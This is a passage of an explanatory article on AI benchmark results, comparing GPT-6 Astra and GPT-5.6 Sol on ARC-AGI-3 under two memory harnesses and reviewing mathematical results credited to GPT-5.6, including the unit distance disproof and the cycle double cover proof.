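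With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores fall within about three points of one another. This would make sense if Astra had to keep working out the game again with the Standard harness. A player that remembers its conclusions can make most of its moves with little thought, but without them it has to reconstruct the rules and the plan from the record on every turn, which may take more reasoning than low effort allows.

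Sol already ran at max effort, so a higher setting couldn't have raised its score. OpenAI noticed in July that Sol deliberated at length over each action, which looks like the same problem of the model repeatedly working out conclusions it had already reached.

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max differ by less than one game is worth. The gap between harnesses is much more reliable, because it appears in all six comparisons and is always at least 35 points.

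Across the public and semi-private games, the Provider Adapter was also about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens in the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra won with both harnesses. These are only about a third of the 480 possible combinations (80 games at six effort levels), and presumably the easier ones. They leave out every game that Astra could win only with the better memory.

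### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort. The gap is equivalent to almost ten perfect games, so it probably isn't luck. This suggests that more reasoning doesn't always help.

ARC Prize's post doesn't explain this result. One possible explanation is that the Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, any reasoning has to appear in the visible reply, so the harness keeps it. At low effort, the model reasons briefly in private and writes a short note, and the harness keeps only the note. The model might therefore have more of its earlier plan available with private reasoning off than at low effort.

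The June prompt change gives this explanation some support, because it was made in response to ARC Prize's finding that GPT models tended not to think out loud. Astra's replies at the "none" and "low" settings would settle whether the explanation is right. If it is, the replies at "none" should be longer and contain more of the plan.

OpenAI's July experiment didn't show whether retained reasoning or compaction helped Sol more. The bottom row of the table also offers some evidence on this. At the "none" setting, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction. Long visible replies would quickly fill the Standard harness's record and push out the early moves, while compaction would summarize them. Astra isn't Sol, and the two harnesses may differ in other details,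 but this fits the experiment in which Gemini 3.8 Flash kept most of its performance with compaction and notes alone.

### Notes in place of lost reasoning

Astra still won many games with the Standard harness, and its notes help explain how. It wrote in a dense shorthand that it made up as it played. ARC Prize gives several examples from two public games, s5i5 and wa30:

| Astra's note | Game and frame | What it preserves |
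|---|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | s5i5, 219 | The level, how far a part has rotated and how long the mechanisms are |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | s5i5, 219 | A plan of three steps, in order |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | s5i5, 235 | Where to click for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | wa30, 708 | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

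The plan is the most valuable of these when the harness deletes private reasoning. Suppose Astra has extended the mechanism of colour 8. On the next turn, it can read in the plan that it should retract colour 10 to length 2, and it doesn't need to remember why. Without the plan, it would have to work out the last two steps from the picture and might choose different ones.

The click coordinates in Astra's notes protect it against the loss of old messages. If the 175,000-character limit still applied, the harness would have dropped the early part of the game long before frame 235. A model that found the rotation control at frame 10 but didn't write down its position would then have to search the grid for it again. Astra could keep the position by copying a few characters from one note to the next.

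Sol's note about parking a tile in LP85 also recorded a plan, but only one step of it, in an ordinary sentence. ARC Prize had seen notes like Astra's from other models but thought Astra's stood out for their precision and how much information they held. The notes were still an imperfect substitute for memory, because a model can only write down what it expects to need. Astra scored 36 points higher at max effort when the harness kept its reasoning.

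Better notes also make it harder to separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. Part of Astra's lead over Sol with the Standard harness may come from understanding the games better, and part from working better with a harness that loses earlier information.

### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes the moves people made while learning how a game worked, so Astra needed about half as much experience with a new game as the typical person who finished it.

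The RHAE score barely reflects this. An agent that needs half the baseline number of actions has a squared ratio of 400%, but the scoring rule caps it at 115%, which an agent can reach with only 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Near the top of the scale, the score mainly shows whether a model finished the games. Astra scored 99.9% at high effort, so it lost less than a tenth of one game's credit across all 55 games. Failing the last level of one six-level game would have lost more credit than that, so Astra must have finished practically every level.

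The human baseline was not especially hard to beat, since the volunteers had no financial reason to save moves. That can explain why a careful player would use somewhat fewer actions, but hardly why one would need only half as many. People were still far cheaper, at about $13 per game before bonuses, compared with about $342 for Astra's run at high effort with the Provider Adapter.

These figures show that language models can learn such games efficiently, even though they receive each frame as rows of numbers. The figures aren't direct evidence about Sol, because ARC Prize has published no comparison of that kind for it.

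### Why ARC Prize publishes two scores

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it announced that it would report scores from both harnesses from then on. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, in which each model has to decide for itself what to write down. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize has since written both into its testing policy, which requires each result to be labeled with its harness.

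This largely settles the July dispute, because OpenAI gets a test with the settings its customers use and ARC Prize keeps one that is the same for everyone.

People can easily drop the labels when they quote the scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had the Provider Adapter and Sol did not. The technology news site TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

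OpenAI also had six Provider Adapter scores to choose from. TNW reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That is the score at max effort, while the published announcement used the higher score at high effort. Choosing the best of several runs can inflate a score, but the lowest of the six was still 96.7%.

### The current leaderboard

GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November 2026, a result that ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). These are the highest scores in ARC Prize's results table in late November, together with Sol's. The last column adds the Standard scores from ARC Prize's reports on individual models and from Faisal:

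| Model | Date in the table | Listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (Astra) | 17 November | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 (Astra) | 2 September | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% | — |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% | — |
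| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 35.00% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 10.05% | — |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol) | 9 July | 7.78% | 7.78% |

The results table gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their results with the Provider Adapter, and the score for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably does too. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 are from before that harness existed, so the table compares models with good memory to models without it.

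The harness also changes which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but is behind Astra in the listed scores. Without its provider's memory features, Gemini 4 Argon loses nearly 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra about 30, while Fable 5.2 seems to lose only about 16. Several of the best models now score close to 100% with the Provider Adapter, so it can hardly separate them, while the Standard harness still does.

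Some kinds of models still score below Sol. In October, an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%.

### The missing run of Sol

A verified run of Sol with the Provider Adapter would be the most direct evidence about its low score, but ARC Prize has published none. Cost may be the reason, as it was when the foundation decided against retesting older models in June. However, one more run of Sol would have added little to the cost of the twelve Astra runs, which total about $358,000 at retail prices. Each of those runs exceeded the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows for a single run.

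Without it, the best substitute is the rough estimate from OpenAI's experiment on the public games, which puts Sol at about 22% to 33% on the semi-private set with better memory. Astra scored 98.6% at max effort under those conditions. The distance from Sol's 7.78% to that score is about 91 points, and there are two ways to divide it:

| Order of the changes | Points from the harness | Points from the model |
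|---|---|---|
| Replace Sol with Astra, then improve the memory | 36 | 55 |
| Improve Sol's memory, then replace it with Astra | 14 to 25 (estimated) | 66 to 76 (estimated) |

The results differ because Astra could do more with a good memory than Sol could. The model accounts for about 60% to 84% of the gap in scores, depending on whether the model or the harness is changed first. The harness may well have cut Sol's score to between a quarter and a third of what it would otherwise have been, but Sol with a better memory would still have failed most of what Astra solved.

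## The Erdős conjecture and other mathematics credited to GPT-5.6

Sol failed most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in the same month GPT-5.6 proved a conjecture that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Alberto Romero noted the contrast on the day of the release, writing that refuting an Erdős conjecture was "a piece of cake" for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He didn't name the conjecture or the model.

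He most likely meant the unit distance conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an OpenAI model disproved. There is no good reason to credit that result to GPT-5.6. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 20 May, five weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, and attributed it to an unnamed internal general-purpose reasoning model. The company does not appear to have linked that model to GPT-5.6 since. Given the timing, the model could have been an early version of GPT-5.6, but that is a guess.

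GPT-5.6 has better claims to other results:

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Model credited |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | 20 May | Unnamed internal OpenAI model |
| Cycle double cover conjecture proved | 10 July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| Dinitz-Garg-Goemans cost conjecture disproved | 22 July | GPT-5.6 Pro |
| Erdős problem 119 | Unclear | GPT-5.6, but unconfirmed |

### The unit distance problem

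The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates it with nine dots. Placing them in a line at one-inch intervals gives eight pairs that are an inch apart, while a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12.

Larger grids do better if the spacing is less than an inch. Suppose neighbouring points are 1/√5 of an inch apart. Then two points are exactly an inch apart if one is a single step across and two steps up from the other, because 1² + 2² = 5. A point well inside the grid has eight partners of this kind, compared with four in the ordinary grid. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The edges of a small grid get in the way, but a large grid benefits:

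| Grid | Points | Pairs, spacing 1 | Pairs, spacing 1/√5 | Pairs, spacing 1/√65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 180 | 288 | 144 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 38,808 | 72,144 |

Erdős showed in 1946 that a carefully chosen spacing gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. Because log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, meaning that the maximum would be *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

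The conjecture is false if, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs. OpenAI's model proved that such sets exist but didn't give a value for δ. Will Sawin (2026) then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that δ can be about 0.014.

The new arrangements overtake the grids only at enormous sizes. The grid of 10,000 points has 72,144 pairs, or about *n*^1.21, which is a higher exponent than 1.014. But the best exponent for a grid keeps falling towards 1 as the grid grows, while the new arrangements stay above 1.014 however large they get. That is enough, because the conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

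### How the disproof works

A square grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose points form a lattice, a kind of grid, in many dimensions. It chose lattices in which many steps between points have length 1 when projected onto a plane, then projected a block of lattice points onto that plane.

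An example with invented numbers shows where the fixed δ comes from. If each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit distances per point by 1.1, then *d* dimensions give *n* = 1,000^*d* points, each with about 1.1^*d* unit distances, which equals *n*^0.014. The exponent is the same for every *d*, so it doesn't fall towards zero as the set grows.

The hard part is keeping the second factor above 1 in every dimension. The model did this using existing results in algebraic number theory about infinite sequences of number systems called class field towers. Erdős had used more and more prime numbers in a fixed number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system.

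Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One simple choice of numbers in that version gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so Sawin's 0.014 took considerable further work. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) mentions a later value of about 0.0316. The best upper bound, from 1984, is still about *n*^(4/3), which leaves a wide range for the true answer.

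The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation. He had at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim that this had happened.

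Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs erdosproblems.com, a catalogue he began in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems were still open, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). He explained that to find the counterexample, a mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow more complicated but found the idea daunting.

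Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard was less impressed by the difficulty. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. Her claim is hard to test but consistent with Bloom's explanation, since nobody had a reason to bring those experts together. Wood also complained that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work, which a human author who knew of it would have had to cite.

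### The cycle double cover conjecture

The strongest result that clearly belongs to GPT-5.6 is in graph theory. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut part of the graph off from the rest. The cycle double cover conjecture states that every graph without bridges has a collection of loops such that every edge is in exactly two of them. Bridges are excluded because a loop that crossed one could not get back without using it again.

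Take four points, each joined to the other three, which makes six edges. Three loops are enough, as Sang-il Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, notes:

| Edge | Loop A: 1-2-3-4-1 | Loop B: 1-2-4-3-1 | Loop C: 1-3-2-4-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | Yes | |
| 1–3 | | Yes | Yes |
| 1–4 | Yes | | Yes |
| 2–3 | Yes | | Yes |
| 2–4 | | Yes | Yes |
| 3–4 | Yes | Yes | |

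Finding such loops for one small graph is easy, but the conjecture covers every bridgeless graph, including very large and irregular ones. Most reports called it 50 years old because several mathematicians stated it independently in the 1970s. In *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Cun-Quan Zhang (2026) argues from a 1987 letter by the graph theorist William Tutte that the problem is at least 80 years old.

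OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (Sol with the ultra setting). GPT-5.6 Sol, used through Codex, also helped write the paper.

The proof is about two pages long. A standard argument shows that it is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. By a theorem from the 1970s, one can label each edge of such a graph with three binary digits, not all 0, so that the three labels at each point have an even number of 1s in every position. For example, the labels at one point might be 100, 010 and 110.

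The new step replaces each label with a pair of labels. At the point in the example, the pairs could be:

| Edge's original label | New pair |
|---|---|
| 100 | 000 and 100 |
| 010 | 100 and 110 |
| 110 | 000 and 110 |

Each of the labels 000, 100 and 110 now appears on exactly two of the three edges. If the same is true at every point, the edges that carry 000 form closed loops, because a path that arrives at a point along one such edge can always leave along the other. The same goes for every other label. Each edge has two labels, so it is in exactly two loops.

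The pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge may not match. All the pairs at a point can be shifted together by adding the same three digits to each, so the question is whether some set of shifts makes every edge match. Sol turned this into a system of equations in which each digit is 0 or 1. If the system had no solution, a certain sum would have to be odd. But the sum counts each relevant edge twice, once from each end, so it is always even and the system has a solution.

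There are eight possible labels, so the proof gives at most eight groups of loops. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reported this as eight loops, but one group can contain many separate loops. According to Oum, it is still unknown whether five groups are always enough.

The mathematician Johannes Carmesin confirms in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof is correct. Several teams, including his, have also checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Jim Geelen (2026) rewrote the argument in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* to make it easier to follow, and Oum wrote a version for advanced undergraduates.

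### What the prompt supplied

OpenAI also released the instructions it had given Sol, in *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*. In them, OpenAI defined every term, stated exactly what Sol had to prove, and told it to assume that a complete proof exists. Sol could use up to 64 agents at a time. OpenAI asked for diverse approaches and told Sol not to let most agents know which approach looked best, so that they wouldn't all follow the same idea. Other agents had to look for flaws in each proposed proof, using a list of likely errors.

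The prompt ruled out partial results and explanations of why the problem is hard. Sol could look up standard mathematics on the web but not search for a solution to the conjecture. It was supposed to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. It finished in just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. That seems right, but the assurance that a proof exists is also a hint about the mathematics. Gowers had proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it, and his first example of a hint was whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. He thought this hint would have been especially valuable for the unit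 distance problem, because almost everyone was looking in the wrong direction. OpenAI gave Sol this hint at the start for the cycle double cover conjecture, where it was probably worth less because the conjecture turned out to be true and mathematicians had mostly tried to prove it.

Bloom called the result "a very nice proof" and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspects that people tried the most natural way of labelling the edges, saw it fail and gave up, while the model kept trying small variations. He also traced the main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper doesn't cite. Bloom assumes the earlier work was a big influence, because such models usually start by looking for all the papers on a problem. The missing citation doesn't make the proof less correct, but someone who reads only OpenAI's paper could easily think that Sol came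 up with the whole strategy.

### The counterexample with costs of 58 and 60

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is about deliveries from one source to several customers. Deliveries are cheaper and easier to plan if an order can be split between routes, but in practice an order may have to stay together. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that any split plan can be turned into an unsplit one without adding more than the largest order to the load on any road. Goemans then conjectured that this is always possible without raising the total cost.

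Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample on 22 July, from a conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro in ChatGPT. It has only three customers, each with a paid route and a free one:

| Customer | Order | Price per unit, paid route | Split plan: paid / free | Cost, split | Cost if the whole order takes the paid route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 10 / 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 6 / 4 | 18 | 30 |
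| 3 | 15 | 2 | 10 / 5 | 20 | 30 |

The split plan costs 58. A plan without splitting can match or beat that only if at least two customers take their free routes, since two paid routes already cost 60. But the free routes share a road with three stretches. Customer 1's free route uses the first two stretches, and the free routes of customers 2 and 3 use all three. Customer 3's paid route also uses the first stretch.

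The largest order is 15, so each stretch may carry 15 more than in the split plan. That is too little for any two customers to go free:

| Customers on free routes | Stretch that overflows | Load in the split plan | Limit | Load without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First | 24 | 39 | 40 |
| 1 and 3 | Second | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| 2 and 3 | Third | 9 | 24 | 25 |

Each of the three combinations exceeds the limit by one unit, so at least two customers must pay. Every permitted unsplit plan therefore costs at least 60, and the conjecture is false.

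Anyone can check the counterexample by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with Isabelle, another proof-checking program, in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) describes a separate program that checked all eight ways of choosing the routes, and identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Pro.

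The example is small enough that someone could have found it at any time since Goemans made the conjecture, in 2000 or earlier. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody did. Even with the right network and a restricted set of possible prices, only about one in 1.2 million combinations of the remaining numbers would work. The model first ruled out thousands of other candidates by computer. It then simplified the problem by treating customers 1 and 3 alike, and derived conditions that the numbers had to meet. Ge and colleagues place its method somewhere between blind search and a full theory.

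Rybin needed only four short prompts. In the first, he told the model to construct a counterexample, so this prompt too revealed whether to seek a proof or a disproof. In the other three, he mostly told it to keep going, and the last began "It's enough of partial results." He didn't suggest a network or any numbers in any of the four.

### Problem 119 and a shared result

Erdős problem 119 concerns points placed one after another on a circle of radius 1. *M*ₙ is the largest product that can be obtained by multiplying the distances from a single position on the circle to each of the first *n* points. If the first two points are at the far left and far right of the circle, *M*₂ is 2. If the third point is at the top, the product is largest at the bottom, where it is √2 × √2 × 2, so *M*₃ is 4.

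Points spaced evenly around the circle would keep the product down to 2, but someone adding points one at a time can't keep them evenly spaced at every stage. Erdős asked three questions about how large *M*ₙ must become, two of which were solved long ago. The third is whether the sum of the first *n* values must eventually exceed *n*^(1+*c*) for some fixed *c* above zero. József Beck showed in 1991 that large values must occur, but they could be too rare to make the sum that big. A copy of Bloom's catalogue entry from January 2026, in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, lists the third question as apparently open.

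GPT-5.6 has since received credit for answering problem 119, but this credit is less well documented than the other two results. The January entry shows only that at least part of the problem was still open then. Until a proof or a mathematician's account links the answer to GPT-5.6, it is safer not to count problem 119 among the model's results.

A better-documented case is a problem about keeping points away from lines. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), written by a human, credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new idea, which improved an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible. The work uses number systems like those in the unit distance disproof, but here the human author chose the general approach and the model supplied a crucial part of it.

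### FrontierMath and unreported failures

Sol's 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is good evidence of mathematical skill. It is weaker evidence of how often Sol can solve open problems, because the problems in that tier already have known answers.

Individual breakthroughs can't answer that question either. Bloom points out that AI companies try many open problems at once and report only the successes, and Wood makes a similar point about false proofs, which mathematicians who use these models see regularly. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a test that also counts the failures. A model is given 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and has to write its solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than Sol, solved two problems (3%).

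Bloom picked those problems for their interest and difficulty, so the 3% success rate doesn't apply to open problems in general. It is still a better comparison for Sol's 7.78% than a list of solved conjectures, because both percentages are calculated with failures included.

### How the working conditions differed

Sol also worked under very different conditions in the two cases:

| | Cycle double cover proof | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
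|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stated exactly, with an assurance that a proof exists | To win, without being told what winning requires |
| Rules | Every term defined | Unknown until the player tries something |
| Agents | Up to 64 at a time | One |
| Form of the work | One long attempt of just under an hour | Many short turns, with private reasoning discarded after each |
| Useful prior knowledge | Decades of research | As little as the designers could manage |
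| Cost of a failed idea | Computing time | Actions, which lower the score |
| Way to check an idea | Test each step of the argument | Make a move and see what happens |

The 64 agents are the most obvious difference but probably not the most important. Rybin got his counterexample from a single conversation, although ChatGPT may have run more than one attempt in the background. In both his conversation and OpenAI's run, the model had a precisely stated problem and could make as many failed attempts as it needed before giving an answer.

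In the games, Sol had to work out what the problem was before it could solve it, and every experiment counted against its score. The persistence that Bloom admired is a handicap under those rules. A model can try a thousand small variations of a proof and still produce a perfect one, but an agent that takes ten times the baseline number of actions on a level would score 1% on it, unless ARC Prize had already stopped the run.

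Coding harnesses make the games more like mathematics, because Sol can test ideas in its own simulation of a game without lowering its score. This probably contributed to its much higher scores with those harnesses, although it still had to discover the rules and goals itself.

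## What commentators concluded from the score

On 9 July 2026, the day of Sol's release, Alberto Romero called the 7.78% score "scandalously bad and scandalously good" in his newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. He thought it was bad because he believed people reliably score above 90%, and good because no other general-purpose language model came close. He overstated how well people do, since the average tester would score about 48%, but Sol was far below that too.

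One commentator found the test more interesting than the model. He asked why he could work out a game in a few minutes when a model that solves Erdős problems could not, and concluded that the games call for a different kind of intelligence.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists distinguished between crystallized and fluid intelligence long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has already built up, such as knowing the multiplication table. Fluid intelligence is the ability to deal with an unfamiliar problem, such as working out what an unlabelled button does.

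Romero takes this idea from François Chollet, who introduced the first ARC-AGI test in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* quotes the paper's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account the knowledge a system starts with (its priors), how much exposure it has had to the new task (its experience), and how far the task is from anything already familiar to it.

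Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account. If two players each need 50 moves to reach the same level of skill at a game, the one who has never played a similar game has shown more intelligence than the one who has played a thousand. This is why Chollet distrusts high scores on familiar tasks. ARC Prize argues that developers with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill they like.

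The RHAE score covers only part of this definition. It measures experience by counting the moves a model needs in a new game, but it doesn't correct for what the model learned in training. ARC Prize tries to deal with those priors by making the games unusual and keeping most of them secret.

Romero explains fluid intelligence with the example of a driver who sees a large shape ahead on a dark, snowy road in Ontario. The driver has never been there and can't tell whether the shape is a fallen tree or a dead moose, but brakes or steers around it anyway. The two kinds of intelligence are hard to separate in this example, because the driver has years of practice at braking.

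Romero considered the 7.78% a "qualitative milestone" because Sol's strength was orienting itself in a new game. Chollet had been more cautious about an earlier milestone. In a January 2025 remark that Willison quotes on his blog, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how intelligent a system is. By that standard, OpenAI's o3 had already progressed from no fluid intelligence to some, and Sol progressed further.

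### Fewer than one game in ten?

Romero wrote that Sol solves "fewer than 1 in 10 games" that he and his readers could beat "with reasonable ease". This misreads the RHAE score as the share of games won. His claim is probably still true, since Sol may have won none of the 55 games used to calculate the score.

The misreading hides the partial progress that Romero himself describes, with Sol understanding most games but losing later. "Reasonable ease" also overstates how easily people complete the games, since they finished fewer than half of their recorded attempts at the easier public ones.

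Other writers misread the human figure. ARC Prize required only that at least two people finish each game, but eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported in March that 100% of human testers had solved every environment on their first try. Anyone who combined that report with the claim that the model wins one game in thirteen would be wrong about both the people and the model.

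Romero made a smaller error about GPT-5.5. He said its 0.43% was the highest score on record when it appeared, but *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

### Better scaffolding or a smarter model

Romero claimed that reaching 50% was "no longer a question of higher smarts but of scaffolding", meaning the software around the model. He thought Sol was intelligent enough for the games and mainly needed help remembering its plans. He compared it to a person taking a memory test in which numbers flash up and disappear. Chimpanzees can beat people at this test, although people are much better at counting.

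He wrote this three weeks before OpenAI reported that better memory had raised Sol's score to 38.3% on the public games. He was right about the direction, but 38.3% is still short of 50%, and the public games are the easier ones. Sol passed 50% only with harnesses that let it write code. A search program does some of the planning, which is much more help than remembering a plan.

The results on hidden games are mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so a stronger model could pass 50% without a better harness. Tufa Labs, which had to work without a frontier model, won the offline competition with 72.56%. That result is the best support for Romero's view, although the team may have gained as much from training its model as from its harness.

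Part of the disagreement is about whether "intelligence" includes planning. If it does, Sol did need to be smarter. In a passage Romero quotes, ARC Prize blames Sol's reasoning because the model "can't compose what it's learned into a working plan". ARC Prize counts planning as one of the four abilities its games test, while Romero treats both planning and memory as things scaffolding can supply.

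TNW's report on the two harnesses, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), goes further than Romero. Its strongest evidence is that Astra scored higher using the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than using the Standard harness at max effort.

But her title claims too much, since Sol did far worse than Astra even with both main memory features. Memory helps a model only after it has found something useful to remember, and Astra was much better at finding such things.

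### The forecast of saturation by the end of the year

Romero also wrote that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of 2026 "if we extend the line on the chart". He was half joking about people who like to extrapolate, and the predicted date depends heavily on which line they choose.

The two main data points were GPT-5.5's 0.43% and Sol's 7.78% about three months later. If scores kept rising by 7.35 points every three months, a model would reach 100% in 2029, but if they kept multiplying by 18, it would reach 100% in late September 2026. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September, a few weeks earlier than the second projection.

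Two data points are very little to base a forecast on, and GPT-6 had the Provider Adapter, which Sol did not. According to Faisal, the highest score with the Standard harness was still 81.2% by early December. Romero's forecast had by then come true only for models that could use their own memory features, not for those that had to rely on their notes.

### Why mathematics but not games?

Commentators and researchers have offered several reasons why Sol could prove a decades-old conjecture and fail at simple games. Four of them lead to different predictions:

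| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The harness deleted Sol's reasoning | The same model does much better with a better memory | Sol's score on the public games almost tripled |
| Models have had little training on such games | They mistake new games for familiar ones, and practice on similar games raises their scores | GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, and Opus 5 gained more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness |
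| Models are weak at planning | They learn the rules but fail on levels that need many steps | This matches ARC Prize's description of Sol's play |
| Models see text instead of a picture | Scores stay low while the frames arrive as numbers | GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games from text |

Astra's result shows that the format is not a hard limit, but it may still have made the games harder for Sol, because a stronger model can overcome a handicap that stops a weaker one.

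Romero has a related idea, that AIs trained on language alone have a cruder mental model of the world than people do. He says Google puts more emphasis on world models than OpenAI and Anthropic. If crude world models were the main obstacle, Google's models should have had an advantage in the games. But Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness in October, less than Astra had scored a month earlier. Comparing two models is a weak test, but the result doesn't support his idea.

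To prove the cycle double cover conjecture, Sol had to combine several steps into one argument, so it can't be bad at long chains of reasoning in general. It could still plan poorly when it isn't sure of the rules. If a plan has ten steps and each depends on a guess that is right 90% of the time, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time. In a proof, Sol can check each doubtful step before relying on it.

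Lost memory is the best-supported explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sol still scored below the average person when it had a better memory. A direct test would be to give Sol a mathematical problem and delete its private reasoning every few lines. If it then did much worse, memory would account for much of the contrast between its performance in mathematics and in the games; otherwise, the difference would have to come mostly from the games themselves.

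ARC Prize favours the explanation based on training. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, with a huge literature and proofs that a computer can verify. The games show players when a level is complete, but their designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. Chollet and colleagues similarly found that the reasoning of 2025's models was limited by what the models knew.

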